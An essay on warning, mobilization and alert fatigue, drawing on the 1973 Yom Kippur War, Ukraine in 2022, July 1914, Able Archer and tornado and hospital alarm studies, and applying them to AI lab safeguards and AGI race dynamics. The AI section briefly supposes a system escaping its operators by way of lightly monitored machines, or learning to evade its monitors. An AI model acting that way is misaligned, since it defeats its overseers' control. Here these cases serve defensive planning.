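In 1973, Israel had a small regular army and relied on reservists for most of its strength. The regulars were supposed to hold the borders until the reserves arrived. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan expected at least two days' warning of an Arab attack, enough time to mobilize.

In April, reports suggested that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army in an operation called Blue-White, which most accounts say cost $10m or more. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said there would be no war, and Egypt did not attack that May. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) reports that insiders admired Zeira for keeping calm, and that afterwards neither Dayan nor Elazar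 readily challenged his judgement.

Warnings returned in September. King Hussein of Jordan flew to Israel in secret on the 25th to tell Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Egypt announced a military exercise beside the Suez Canal for the first week of October, and convoys arrived there every night. Syria had about 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in May. General Israel Tal, Elazar's deputy, argued for calling up reserves because the few Israeli tanks on the Golan Heights could not stop a full attack. He based his argument on what the Syrians were able to do, whatever intelligence officers believed about their plans.

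On 5 October Elazar chose a partial alert instead of calling up the reserves. He raised the readiness of the regular forces and sent reinforcements to the borders, although Zeira still thought war extremely unlikely. Tal prepared for a call-up by arranging for cars with loudspeakers to drive through the cities and for the army's radio station to be ready to broadcast.

At 3:50 the next morning Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A senior Egyptian source had said that the attack would begin that evening. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes the meeting that followed just after eight. Elazar wanted a large mobilization and Dayan a partial one. Meir, who had no military experience, sided with Elazar. She decided against striking first, because Israel would need American help and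 she did not want anyone to accuse it of starting the war.

Joffre reports in *Chief of Staff's diary details dramatic discussions before Yom Kippur War* that at eleven Dayan asked Elazar when the reservists could go home if no attack came. Elazar said they would go home if Egypt cancelled the attack, but not if it had only postponed it by a day or two. The attack began three hours later.

Israel had about ten hours' notice, and more than four of them passed before its leaders met. Reserves would need at least two days to start reaching the Suez Canal, according to The Jerusalem Post. On the Golan Heights, about 180 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel recovered and won the war but lost more than 2,600 soldiers.

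Elazar later told reporters that casualties would have been lower if the army had called up the reserves 24 or 48 hours sooner. He also said that some lower-ranking commanders had not properly followed the order for full alert, the JTA news agency reported. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, credits him with raising the alert against Zeira's advice. But he and Dayan failed to assess how hard it would be for the regular army to hold out alone. A partial alert is a sensible compromise only if the forces on alert can hold out until the others arrive.

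The cost-loss rule shows why the leaders needed a numerical estimate of the probability of war. Suppose a full call-up would have cost $50m, and an earlier one would have saved 500 lives. At the value American agencies use today, about $1.4m per life in 1973 prices, the benefit would have been $700m and the break-even probability about 7%. If Israel's survival was also at stake, the break-even probability was much lower. Intelligence officials told the leaders that the probability of war was "low", which could have meant 10% or 0.1%, so the leaders could not tell whether it was above the break-even point.

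### Did the spring alert cause the autumn delay?

A common explanation for the delay is that Israel had paid for one unnecessary alert and did not want to pay for another. Some evidence supports this. A few days before the war, one of Zeira's senior officers reminded Meir that military intelligence had been right in May. Dayan's question about sending reservists home also suggests that he was thinking about the cost, even when he expected an attack within hours.

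Gelber (2013) disputes the usual story of the spring, arguing from the minutes of government and general staff meetings that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent in April and May. The army called up reservists at that time for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The discussions ended with an order to prepare for war at the end of the summer, which is roughly when it came. If Gelber is right, the spring alert was much less of a false alarm than people remember, and the main question is why the army didn't follow the order.

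Accounts of Egypt's plans also conflict. According to Zeira's obituary, President Sadat intended to attack in May but agreed to wait while Syria received Soviet weapons. If so, Zeira was right about the date for the wrong reason, and his reputation rested on a coincidence. Gelber uses Egyptian memoirs to dispute that Egypt was about to attack.

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed the intelligence service's doctrine. Its partial report, available in English as *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, describes what officers called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Zeira had also promised that he could give enough warning for an orderly call-up. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, adds that leaders feared a full mobilization might itself cause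 escalation.

Part of Zeira's confidence came from secret listening devices inside Egypt, which Meir and her colleagues regarded as insurance against a surprise attack. Former officers and historians say that Zeira kept the devices switched off for most of the final days before the war, because using them risked exposing them and he did not expect an attack. Zeira denied this. If it is true, the leaders were reassured by a lack of warnings from devices that were mostly switched off.

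The doctrine explains Zeira's dismissal of the autumn build-up better than the spring alert does. It was in place before April and would have led him to the same conclusion even if Blue-White had never happened. Elazar had backed the spring preparations, and no war followed, yet he still raised the alert in October. The spring alert probably mattered mainly because it gave Zeira more authority. When no attack follows a precaution, people should ask whether the sceptic had good reasons or was merely lucky.

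Israel made some of the same mistakes fifty years later. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) recounts that Israeli military intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for a mass attack from Gaza in 2022 and judged it too ambitious. In September 2023 some officers feared a limited attack around Yom Kippur, and the army sent extra infantry battalions to the border. Hamas attacked about two weeks later, on 7 October. It had planned to strike on a Saturday or a Jewish holiday, when fewer soldiers would be on guard, and it began by using cheap drones to disable the border's surveillance. The department that military intelligence had set up after 1973 to argue against its own conclusions still existed in 2023. *Bringing Politics Back In* puts some of the blame on political leaders, who had little reason to question a comforting assessment that suited their priorities.

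### Ukraine before the invasion

Ukraine had far more warning. American officials began telling its government in autumn 2021 that Russia might invade, and then said so publicly. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked people to stay calm, and in January 2022 he complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic. His government called up reservists on 23 February and ordered a general mobilization the next day, after the invasion had begun.

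In August 2022 Zelensky told *The Washington Post* why he had not shared the American warnings of an attack with the public. If he had, he said, Ukraine would have lost $7bn a month from October 2021 onwards, people would have fled, and Russia would have taken the country in three days. In his view, many Ukrainians resisted because they were still there when the attack came.

Zelensky's figure of $7bn a month is hard to accept. Ukraine's economy produced about $200bn in 2021, so the figure amounts to roughly 40% of annual output, whereas output fell by about 29% in 2022, with a war on Ukrainian territory. He may have been counting money that investors would have taken out of the country, which is a serious loss but not the same as lost output. Still, a long alarm would have been expensive. Ukraine would have had to sustain it for nearly five months without knowing when it would end, while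 Israel would have had to call up its reserves a few days early.

Many Ukrainians were angry about the interview. Sevgil Musaieva, the editor of the news site *Ukrainska Pravda*, contrasted the $7bn with the people who had died and the rapid fall of the southern city of Kherson. Other critics said that families with small children or elderly relatives could have left in time if the government had been honest with them. Zelensky saw people fleeing as a loss to the country, but fleeing would have protected people in the towns that Russia occupied.

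The government also had options that fell between silence and public alarm. The armed forces moved aircraft and air defences away from their usual bases shortly before the attack, which saved many of them. But they had expected the main attack in the east. A 2022 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one. Quiet preparations could have reduced that gap for a small fraction of $7bn a month, though the government could not have hidden a large call-up of reservists.

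A later public alarm would also have cost less. Based on Zelensky's own figure, an alarm lasting only the final two weeks before the invasion would have cost about $3bn, compared with more than $30bn for one that began in October. But it was hard to know when those two weeks had started. American officials had mentioned 16 February as a possible date for the attack, and Russia invaded eight days after that.

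### What carries over to AI

Reserves are probably the most useful of these devices for a laboratory. Engineers can build a safeguard, test it and leave it switched off, much as a West German battalion maintained tanks that had no crews. A finished safeguard can start working within minutes, far faster than any brigade can mobilize. It needs upkeep, because a safeguard tested on last year's model may fail on this year's. A government's reserves would include signed contracts, specialists with security clearances and draft orders. The American brigade that stayed at home is a good reason to settle the legal questions before the reserves are needed.

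Software can stay on constant alert, though it can be expensive to run and can block harmless requests, but the people who watch it get tired. A week has 168 hours and one person works about 40 of them, so a laboratory needs five or six people to keep a single seat filled day and night. It makes sense to keep one or two people on duty and the specialists on call, much as the divisions kept a company beside the airfield.

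Tiers are riskier for computers than for brigades. Galvin notes that a single badly protected machine among millions can let an attacker into a military network, so the share of machines that are ready is a poor measure of how safe the network is. An AI system trying to escape its operators could also look for the machines with the least monitoring. A laboratory that watches some systems less closely should make sure nobody can use those systems to reach the others.

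A scale of alert levels would supply some of the emergency thresholds that Somani and colleagues found missing. A laboratory might add monitoring at the lowest level, then cut off its AI agents' internet access, then delay releases, and finally stop training. Elazar's partial alert suggests a way to test such a scale. If a halt takes three days to organise, someone should check that the level below it can contain the problem for three days.

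The engineer on duty should be able to stop a suspicious system without asking permission, since losing a few hours does little harm. Restarting it should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for the project's deadlines. Withdrawing a product from customers does much more harm each day, so an order to do that should expire unless someone renews it.

A sudden call-up on the eve of an attack is harder to copy for AI threats because there is less visible warning. Israel could count Syrian tanks and Ukraine's allies could photograph Russian camps, but nobody can photograph a group using a model to design a pathogen, or see from outside that a new system has learned to evade its monitors. Israel misread even the visible evidence, and Ukraine could not be sure of the date. The difficulty of getting clear warning is a reason to rely more on standing readiness.

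*Early Warning Revisited*, a 2025 study by the Israeli military, recommends that intelligence services watch for changes that undermine their own assumptions as well as for attacks. A laboratory or ministry could do this fairly cheaply by writing down the beliefs that justify its present level of readiness, such as "novices can't follow the model's laboratory instructions", and testing each one whenever a stronger model appears.

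It is also harder to know when an AI emergency is over. Reservists can go home when the armies across the border leave, but a dangerous AI capability remains, and other developers soon learn to reproduce it. A temporary restriction on one model can give defenders time to patch their systems or engineers time to finish a safeguard, so it makes sense to lift the restriction once they have done that work.

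## Preparations that provoke a rival

When a government calls up its reservists, other countries often can't tell whether it fears an attack or is planning one. A nervous neighbour may call up its own army, and the first government will then feel that its fear was justified. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It is most dangerous when the same forces can attack or defend and when striking first gives a large advantage.

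The break-even formula treats the probability of a threat as fixed, but here it depends on what the official does. Let p₀ be the probability of an attack if the official does nothing and p₁ the probability if the official prepares. Preparing is worthwhile when

p₀ × L − p₁ × (1 − e) × L > C + D

Suppose the $1,000bn cyberattack would come from a rival state. The emergency programme involves collecting software flaws, and the rival's spies think this is preparation for an attack on their country. The rival becomes more likely to strike first, which raises the probability of the cyberattack from 3% to 4%.

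| | Probability of attack | Average remaining loss | Programme, including damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3% | $30bn | $0 | $30bn |
| Prepare, rival doesn't react | 3% | $18bn | $9bn | $27bn |
| Prepare, rival takes fright | 4% | $24bn | $9bn | $33bn |
| Prepare, rival gives up | 2% | $12bn | $9bn | $21bn |

The programme saves $3bn on average if the rival doesn't react, but costs $3bn more than doing nothing if the rival feels threatened. It breaks even if preparing raises the probability to 3.5%. An official can easily miss the loss, because putting the raised probability of 4% into the original formula gives a net benefit of $7bn, which makes the rival's reaction seem to prove that the programme was needed.

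Provoking a rival does less harm if the protection is nearly complete. The extra percentage point costs $6bn here because the programme leaves 60% of the loss in place. If it left only 10%, the extra point would cost $1bn.

### July 1914

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Russia, which supported Serbia, wanted to pressure Austria, but its generals had no good plan for mobilizing against Austria alone. They feared that improvising one would disrupt a later mobilization against Germany. Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and approved it again the next day.

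Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so every day of Russian mobilization made the German plan less likely to work. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later.

The historian A.J.P. Taylor called this "war by timetable". According to the summary in RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011), he thought politicians largely lost control once they had ordered mobilization, because moving armies by rail required elaborate plans that were hard to change. Herwig disagrees in *The Marne, 1914*, arguing that no government mentioned an unstoppable timetable when it chose war and that civilian leaders weighed their options. The plans were also less rigid than Taylor's phrase suggests. *War Planning* describes anxious, poorly informed people who reversed decisions at the last minute and sometimes improvised major changes.

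According to The National Interest's *The Great War*, historians now give less weight to the idea that World War I was an accident. But Germany's leaders may have chosen war partly because of Russia's actions. A contributor to a 2017 H-Diplo/ISSF forum argues that historians who blame Germany have underestimated how much it was reacting to Russian moves. The contributor adds that Russia and France were deceptive about those moves, which suggests they knew the risk.

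The mobilization timetables of 1914 probably didn't force anyone to fight, but they made waiting look dangerous. In *Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) shows that Europeans increasingly believed attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short. To anyone who believed this, a delay of a few days could seem enough to lose the war. Four years of trench warfare proved the belief wrong. A mobilization plan with a safe stopping point would have given leaders more time, even if some would have used it badly.

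### Israel's call-ups of 1959 and 1967

On the evening of 1 April 1959, Israel's national radio announced a call-up of reservists and read out code words for their units. The army had announced earlier exercises in advance, but it did not announce this one because it wanted to see how people would respond to a real emergency. Many Israelis thought war had begun. Foreign stations reported the mobilization within fifteen minutes, and Syria began moving troops towards the border.

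Two hours passed before the radio announced that the call-up was only an exercise. The heads of the reserves and of military intelligence lost their jobs. But the chief of staff, Haim Laskov, later told the historian Yoav Gelber that the call-up was meant to lure Egyptian reconnaissance planes into an ambush. If so, the neighbours were right that it was more than a drill, although they were mistaken about an invasion.

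Israel mobilized for about three weeks in 1967. In mid-May, President Nasser of Egypt moved troops into Sinai after receiving a false Soviet report that Israel was massing forces on Syria's border. The historian Benny Morris writes that Nasser checked the report and learned that it was false, so fear of Israel can't fully explain the move. Nasser then expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran, through which Israel received 90% of its oil.

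Israel called up so many men that its economy almost stopped. Israel couldn't keep them mobilized for long, whereas Egypt could leave its regular soldiers in Sinai. When Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, went to the former prime minister David Ben-Gurion for reassurance, Ben-Gurion accused him of endangering the country by mobilizing.

Waiting had some value, since Egypt cancelled a planned attack at the last minute on 27 May. But the cost of the mobilization put pressure on Israel's government to attack or send the reservists home. Other pressures grew too. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May, Iraqi troops began arriving in Jordan the next day, and Israeli generals were confident of winning. The cabinet decided on war on 4 June, and Israel attacked the next morning. Israel might have attacked even if mobilizing had been free, but the cost limited how long its leaders could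 wait, and Egypt's leaders had no such limit.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO staff in Western Europe rehearsed how the alliance would begin using nuclear weapons. They did this every year, but that year's exercise, Able Archer 83, included new procedures and came two months after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been looking for signs of a nuclear first strike. During the exercise, the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

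Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. In 1990 the US president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

Several historians doubt that Able Archer brought war close. Simon Miles, who used archives in Eastern Europe, argues that the Soviet Union and its allies followed the exercise closely and did not expect it to turn into an attack. Some of the reports of alarm came through Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain. He said officers sent Moscow the warning signs it asked for even when they didn't believe them. Many Soviet military records are still closed, so the danger may have been greater than these historians think. But Able Archer is weak evidence that an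 exercise can nearly start a war, and the case for announcing exercises in advance doesn't depend on it.

### Fear of a rival's lead in AI

Governments may also fear that a rival will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

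Researchers disagree about whether that advantage exists. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely invade or coerce a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could hide its weapons, use decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon therefore sees less reason for extreme measures to stop China from getting AGI first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a country with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might overcome nuclear deterrence.

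Leaders will act on what they believe about this, whoever is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks fear of falling behind could lead a state to attack a rival's laboratories or data centres. But Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case attacking them would be counterproductive.

### Why a shared disaster may not stop a race

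Most people would expect countries to slow down if the race might destroy them both. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes conditions in which they wouldn't. Two countries can each deploy a powerful AI system, and whichever does so first wins the whole prize, V, after paying a cost, I. There is a probability q that the system proves impossible to control, in which case each country loses R. The average results are:

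- for the country that deploys first: (1 − q) × V − q × R − I
- for the country that waits while the other deploys: −q × R

The advantage of going first is the difference between them, (1 − q) × V − I. The size of the disaster, R, cancels out.

For example, suppose the prize is $1,000bn, deploying costs $100bn, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each country $20,000bn. The first country to deploy loses $1,200bn on average, but the country that waits loses $2,000bn. Each prefers to go first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region".

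In this model, the race would not slow down if a smaller AI disaster convinced leaders that the danger was greater than they had thought. It could even speed up if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. For example, a country that puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it deploys and 15% if its rival does has an extra incentive worth $1,000bn to go first.

The argument assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back, in which case neither country loses anything. With the numbers above, waiting is better if the chance of that is more than 40%. If the disaster would cost each country $80,000bn, a chance of just over 10% is enough. So a larger disaster does encourage restraint, as long as each side thinks the other might also hold back. Tan notes that an earlier RAND study similarly found that two countries could keep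 cooperating if the danger outweighed the advantage of going first. Tan responds that this finding applies before a race begins, when countries can still choose whether to join.

Tan's model also assumes that the loser gets nothing. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed loser would keep its independence and could still share in the benefits, so there would be less reason to hurry. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share by treaty. In the example with a $20,000bn disaster, that share would have to be about 49% for the countries to wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. A country that expects to win seems unlikely to agree to that.

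Inspections would help while both countries are far from finishing their AI systems, because each could see that it had time for safety work. Near the end, inspections could do harm, because a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

### Threatening to sabotage the other side

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect countries to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating through AI. They want to turn this into a deterrent called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a country tried to race ahead, its rivals would start by covertly interfering with the training of its models and escalate, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centres.

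Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious time to attack. Each country would grow more suspicious of the other and would have a reason to finish its own system before an attack came.

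Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They argue that steps agreed in advance would at least give countries time to negotiate. They also think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise have little interest in. They are right that the fear exists anyway, but a public plan to attack data centres would probably add to it, and the benefit depends on both sides interpreting each step correctly during a crisis.

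In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that Chinese threats or attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. This is the product of three guesses: a 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it will then act, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Someone can therefore find each step of the argument likely and still doubt the conclusion.

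MAIM also makes ordinary security look threatening. If a rival can no longer slow a laboratory with a cyberattack, it may consider a missile strike. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM might not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaknesses left open for a foreign government may also help criminals steal a dangerous model.

### Choosing preparations that alarm a rival less

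| Preparation | Why a rival might feel threatened | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software, stockpiling vaccines | Little reason, unless the research behind it is secret | Useful against many threats |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Almost none | A government can explain an accident before others mistake it for an attack |
| Export controls on AI chips | They hold back its economy as well as its weapons | They buy time and keep chips from terrorists |
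| Plans to sabotage AI projects | It may expect an attack and strike first | They might stop a reckless project when talks fail |
| Secret crash programme | It looks like a bid for dominance | It protects against a rival's own secret programme |

The first two are the easiest to justify. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on surviving whatever AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country good at handling accidents and misuse will also gain more from AI in the long run. But resilience may not be enough if a rival can win a decisive advantage. Mazarr, who also favours both resilience and pledges not to attack, wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall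 far behind, though that investment could look much like racing to China.

Export controls can give a leading AI company more time to make its models safer. A company with a year's lead can spend several months on this, but one with a week's lead probably can't. The controls are more useful if the company has committed to using its lead that way. But controls that work well could also make an attack more likely. Delaney points out that China has little reason to attack if it expects to catch up quickly, and that a shortage of computing power could stop it from catching up even with stolen American models.

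A secret crash programme is harder to defend. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That fear was reasonable given what Americans knew, but Germany never came close to building one, and Soviet spies found out about the project despite the secrecy. A government considering a secret AI programme should ask how the programme would look to a rival that discovered it halfway through.

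Announcing exercises and explaining what a programme is for can avoid some of the provocation at little cost. In the cyberattack example, if explaining the programme to the rival kept the probability at 3.4% instead of 4%, the total cost would fall from $33bn to $29.4bn, slightly less than the cost of doing nothing.

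## False alarms and alert fatigue

A warning can provoke a rival and wear out the people who have to respond to it. If the threat doesn't materialize, some of them may ignore the next warning. Officials who fear this may stay silent until they are nearly certain, so they might never warn anyone about a threat that has a 3% chance of happening.

### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Suppose that 2% of new AI models have a dangerous ability, and that a laboratory has a test that detects 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). If the laboratory tested 10,000 models, 200 would be dangerous and the test would flag 180 of them. It would also flag 490 of the 9,800 harmless models. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, about 27%, would be real.

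The same calculation works for any detector. If t is the probability of the threat, d the share of threats that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

d × t / (d × t + f × (1 − t))

Catching every dangerous model would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 29%, because harmless models, which cause the false alarms, are much more numerous. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise the share to 42%. The share is far lower for rarer threats. If one user in 10,000 were planning an attack, about one in 560 alarms from a monitor with the same accuracy would be real, and a company that acted on every alarm would mostly block harmless requests.

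An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. In this example, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 2% to 27%, well above the probability at which many precautions become worthwhile. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.2%.

### When many false alarms are a fair price

Most people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast, because they could die if it stayed silent in a real fire. Nesse (2018) uses this comparison in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why bodies so often react, for example with panic or vomiting, to dangers that aren't there.

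In Nesse's example, an animal burns 100 calories running away from a noise and would lose 10,000 in a lion attack. If running gives complete protection, then under the cost-loss rule the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, about 99 in 100 escapes are unnecessary, but the animal is still right to run each time. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the false alarm ratio across all its escapes would be lower than 99%.

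The principle is less reliable when responding uses a lot of resources and the danger doesn't go away. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that uses up its food reserves whenever it flees and has to build them up before it can breed. If predators were always common, the animal did best by ignoring more signs of danger, because fleeing left it hungrier and it still had to feed among the same predators later. It did better to flee readily if the danger was likely to pass soon.

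A laboratory that stopped work at every sign of a threat that never goes away would use up its money and its staff's patience in a similar way. But engineers can use a pause to repair a safeguard, while an animal can't make predators rarer by hiding. The model is therefore a better argument against pauses in which nobody fixes anything than against pauses used for repairs.

### How people's response changes the best threshold

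*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns dollar values to the outcomes in Aesop's fable. Six villagers who spend an hour chasing a wolf together lose $60 of work, and a wolf would kill about $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

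Roulston and Smith built a model in which compliance depends on the warning threshold, which is how likely an event has to be before forecasters give a warning. In the simplest version, forecasts of every probability from 0% to 100% are equally common, and compliance equals the threshold. For example, 10% of people respond if forecasters warn at a probability of 10%, rising to 90% if they wait until 90%.

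With a threshold of w and compliance of q, the warnings avert a share q × (1 − w²) of all losses. The table shows what happens when protection costs almost nothing.

| Forecasters warn above | False alarm ratio | Compliance | Losses averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 17% |

The best probability threshold for issuing a warning is 1/√3, or about 58%. If everybody complied, forecasters should warn about almost any risk, because protection is so cheap. The UK Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would look much too high if we didn't account for compliance.

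Forecasts of rare events rarely reach high probabilities, so Roulston and Smith also tried a version of their model in which high forecasts are uncommon. They set the share of people who respond to a warning at w^λ, where w is the probability threshold for issuing a warning and a larger λ means people are less tolerant of false alarms. If λ is 3, 22% of people respond when the threshold is 60%, and 0.1% respond when it is 10%.

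Choosing the best threshold in this version can cut average costs by more than half, but only if the event is fairly common, protection is very cheap and people are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. When events are rare and people are intolerant, it saves less than 5%, because those people respond only when forecasters are almost certain, which almost never happens.

With a threshold of 58%, officials wouldn't warn the public about a threat with a 3% chance. In the simplest version of the model, only 3% of people would act on a warning issued at that probability. An official who believed the model would put most of the effort into precautions that don't depend on the public's response. But Roulston and Smith assumed the relationship between false alarms and compliance, and they describe the real relationship as poorly understood.

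### What Americans do about tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good test of whether false alarms make people stop responding. The warnings themselves are also expensive. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that from 1996 to 2004 Americans spent 234 million hours a year, worth $2.7bn, under tornado warnings.

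Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004. Similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Simmons and Sutter controlled for tornado strength and warning length, but they had no record of what people did when warned.

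For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents soon after 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. Each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio lowered the odds of someone taking protective action by about 2%, so a ten-point difference lowered them by 18%.

Most of these people hadn't noticed the false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated them as very rare or non-existent in their area, and how common people thought false alarms were had no clear connection with what they did. It is hard to see how people could lose trust over false alarms they don't remember. The interviews also came from only 17 places, which had storms of very different strengths, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result too.

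A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. On average, people guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the real figure was about 87%. The real false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, and neither did the number of warnings in their county. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, and people mostly reported relief and gratitude. Statements about future behaviour are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but the survey does count against the idea that false alarms make most people angry.

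Laboratory experiments can vary the false alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They followed the advice less after many false alarms. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes this effect among the 354 participants as moderate. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference, and both very low and very high rates led to worse decisions.

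An online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel also found that people spent less on protection after a warning if earlier warnings had often been false. When the forecasts had tended to miss events, people spent more on protection even without a warning. Misses therefore damage trust too, because people stop assuming they are safe when there is no warning.

False alarms probably make people less likely to heed later warnings, but the effect seems much weaker outside the laboratory than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. An agency that slightly raised its threshold for issuing tornado warnings to please the public would certainly miss more tornadoes, and people might be only a little more likely to heed the warnings it did issue.

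### Lost trust and overload

People may ignore a warning because they don't believe it, or they may believe it but be too tired or busy to respond. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, evacuation sirens went off by mistake so often that residents stopped leaving. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody joined him. One resident said she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real. Residents no longer trust the sirens, so the town needs ones that work.

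In hospitals, the main problem is too many false alarms. Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible. The researchers checked more than 12,000 alarms about irregular heartbeats and found that 89% were false. In a separate study, researchers filmed nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and found that the nurses responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action.

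Boston Medical Center reduced interruptions to nurses on its heart wards by changing the monitors' settings so that only alarms that needed a nurse at once made a sound. Audible alarms fell by 89%, though the monitors were no more accurate than before, and the hospital found no increase in harm to patients.

Analysts in security operations centres, who check alarms about possible computer intrusions, complain of both false alarms and alert fatigue. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms that they called false had correctly detected unusual activity, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. A better detector might not remove those alarms, because someone still has to know what is normal in that organisation.

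It is less clear that the volume of alarms makes analysts miss attacks. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed analysts and their managers and concluded that false positives were not a major hindrance. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 staff, who judged 83% of alarms correctly. Both studies are small, and people may be more careful in a test than at the end of a night shift.

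The best evidence on alert fatigue comes from Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak used location data from 17 million phones to track how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly to shelter at first, but their response was much weaker by late summer.

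Van Dijcke and colleagues tested several explanations for the declining response to alerts. They used the phones' altitude to confirm that people weren't going underground instead. Sheltering indoors couldn't explain the decline either, because the response also fell among people who were away from home. It fell about as much where false alarms had been less common as where they had been more common, which is evidence against lost trust as the cause. The decline was steepest where people had recently spent the most time under alert.

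Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's response to the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of those recorded, and that a sustained response would have prevented another 8% to 15%. They attribute the decline in response mainly to alert fatigue. Some people may instead have decided that the risk to them was small, and phone data can't easily distinguish the two.

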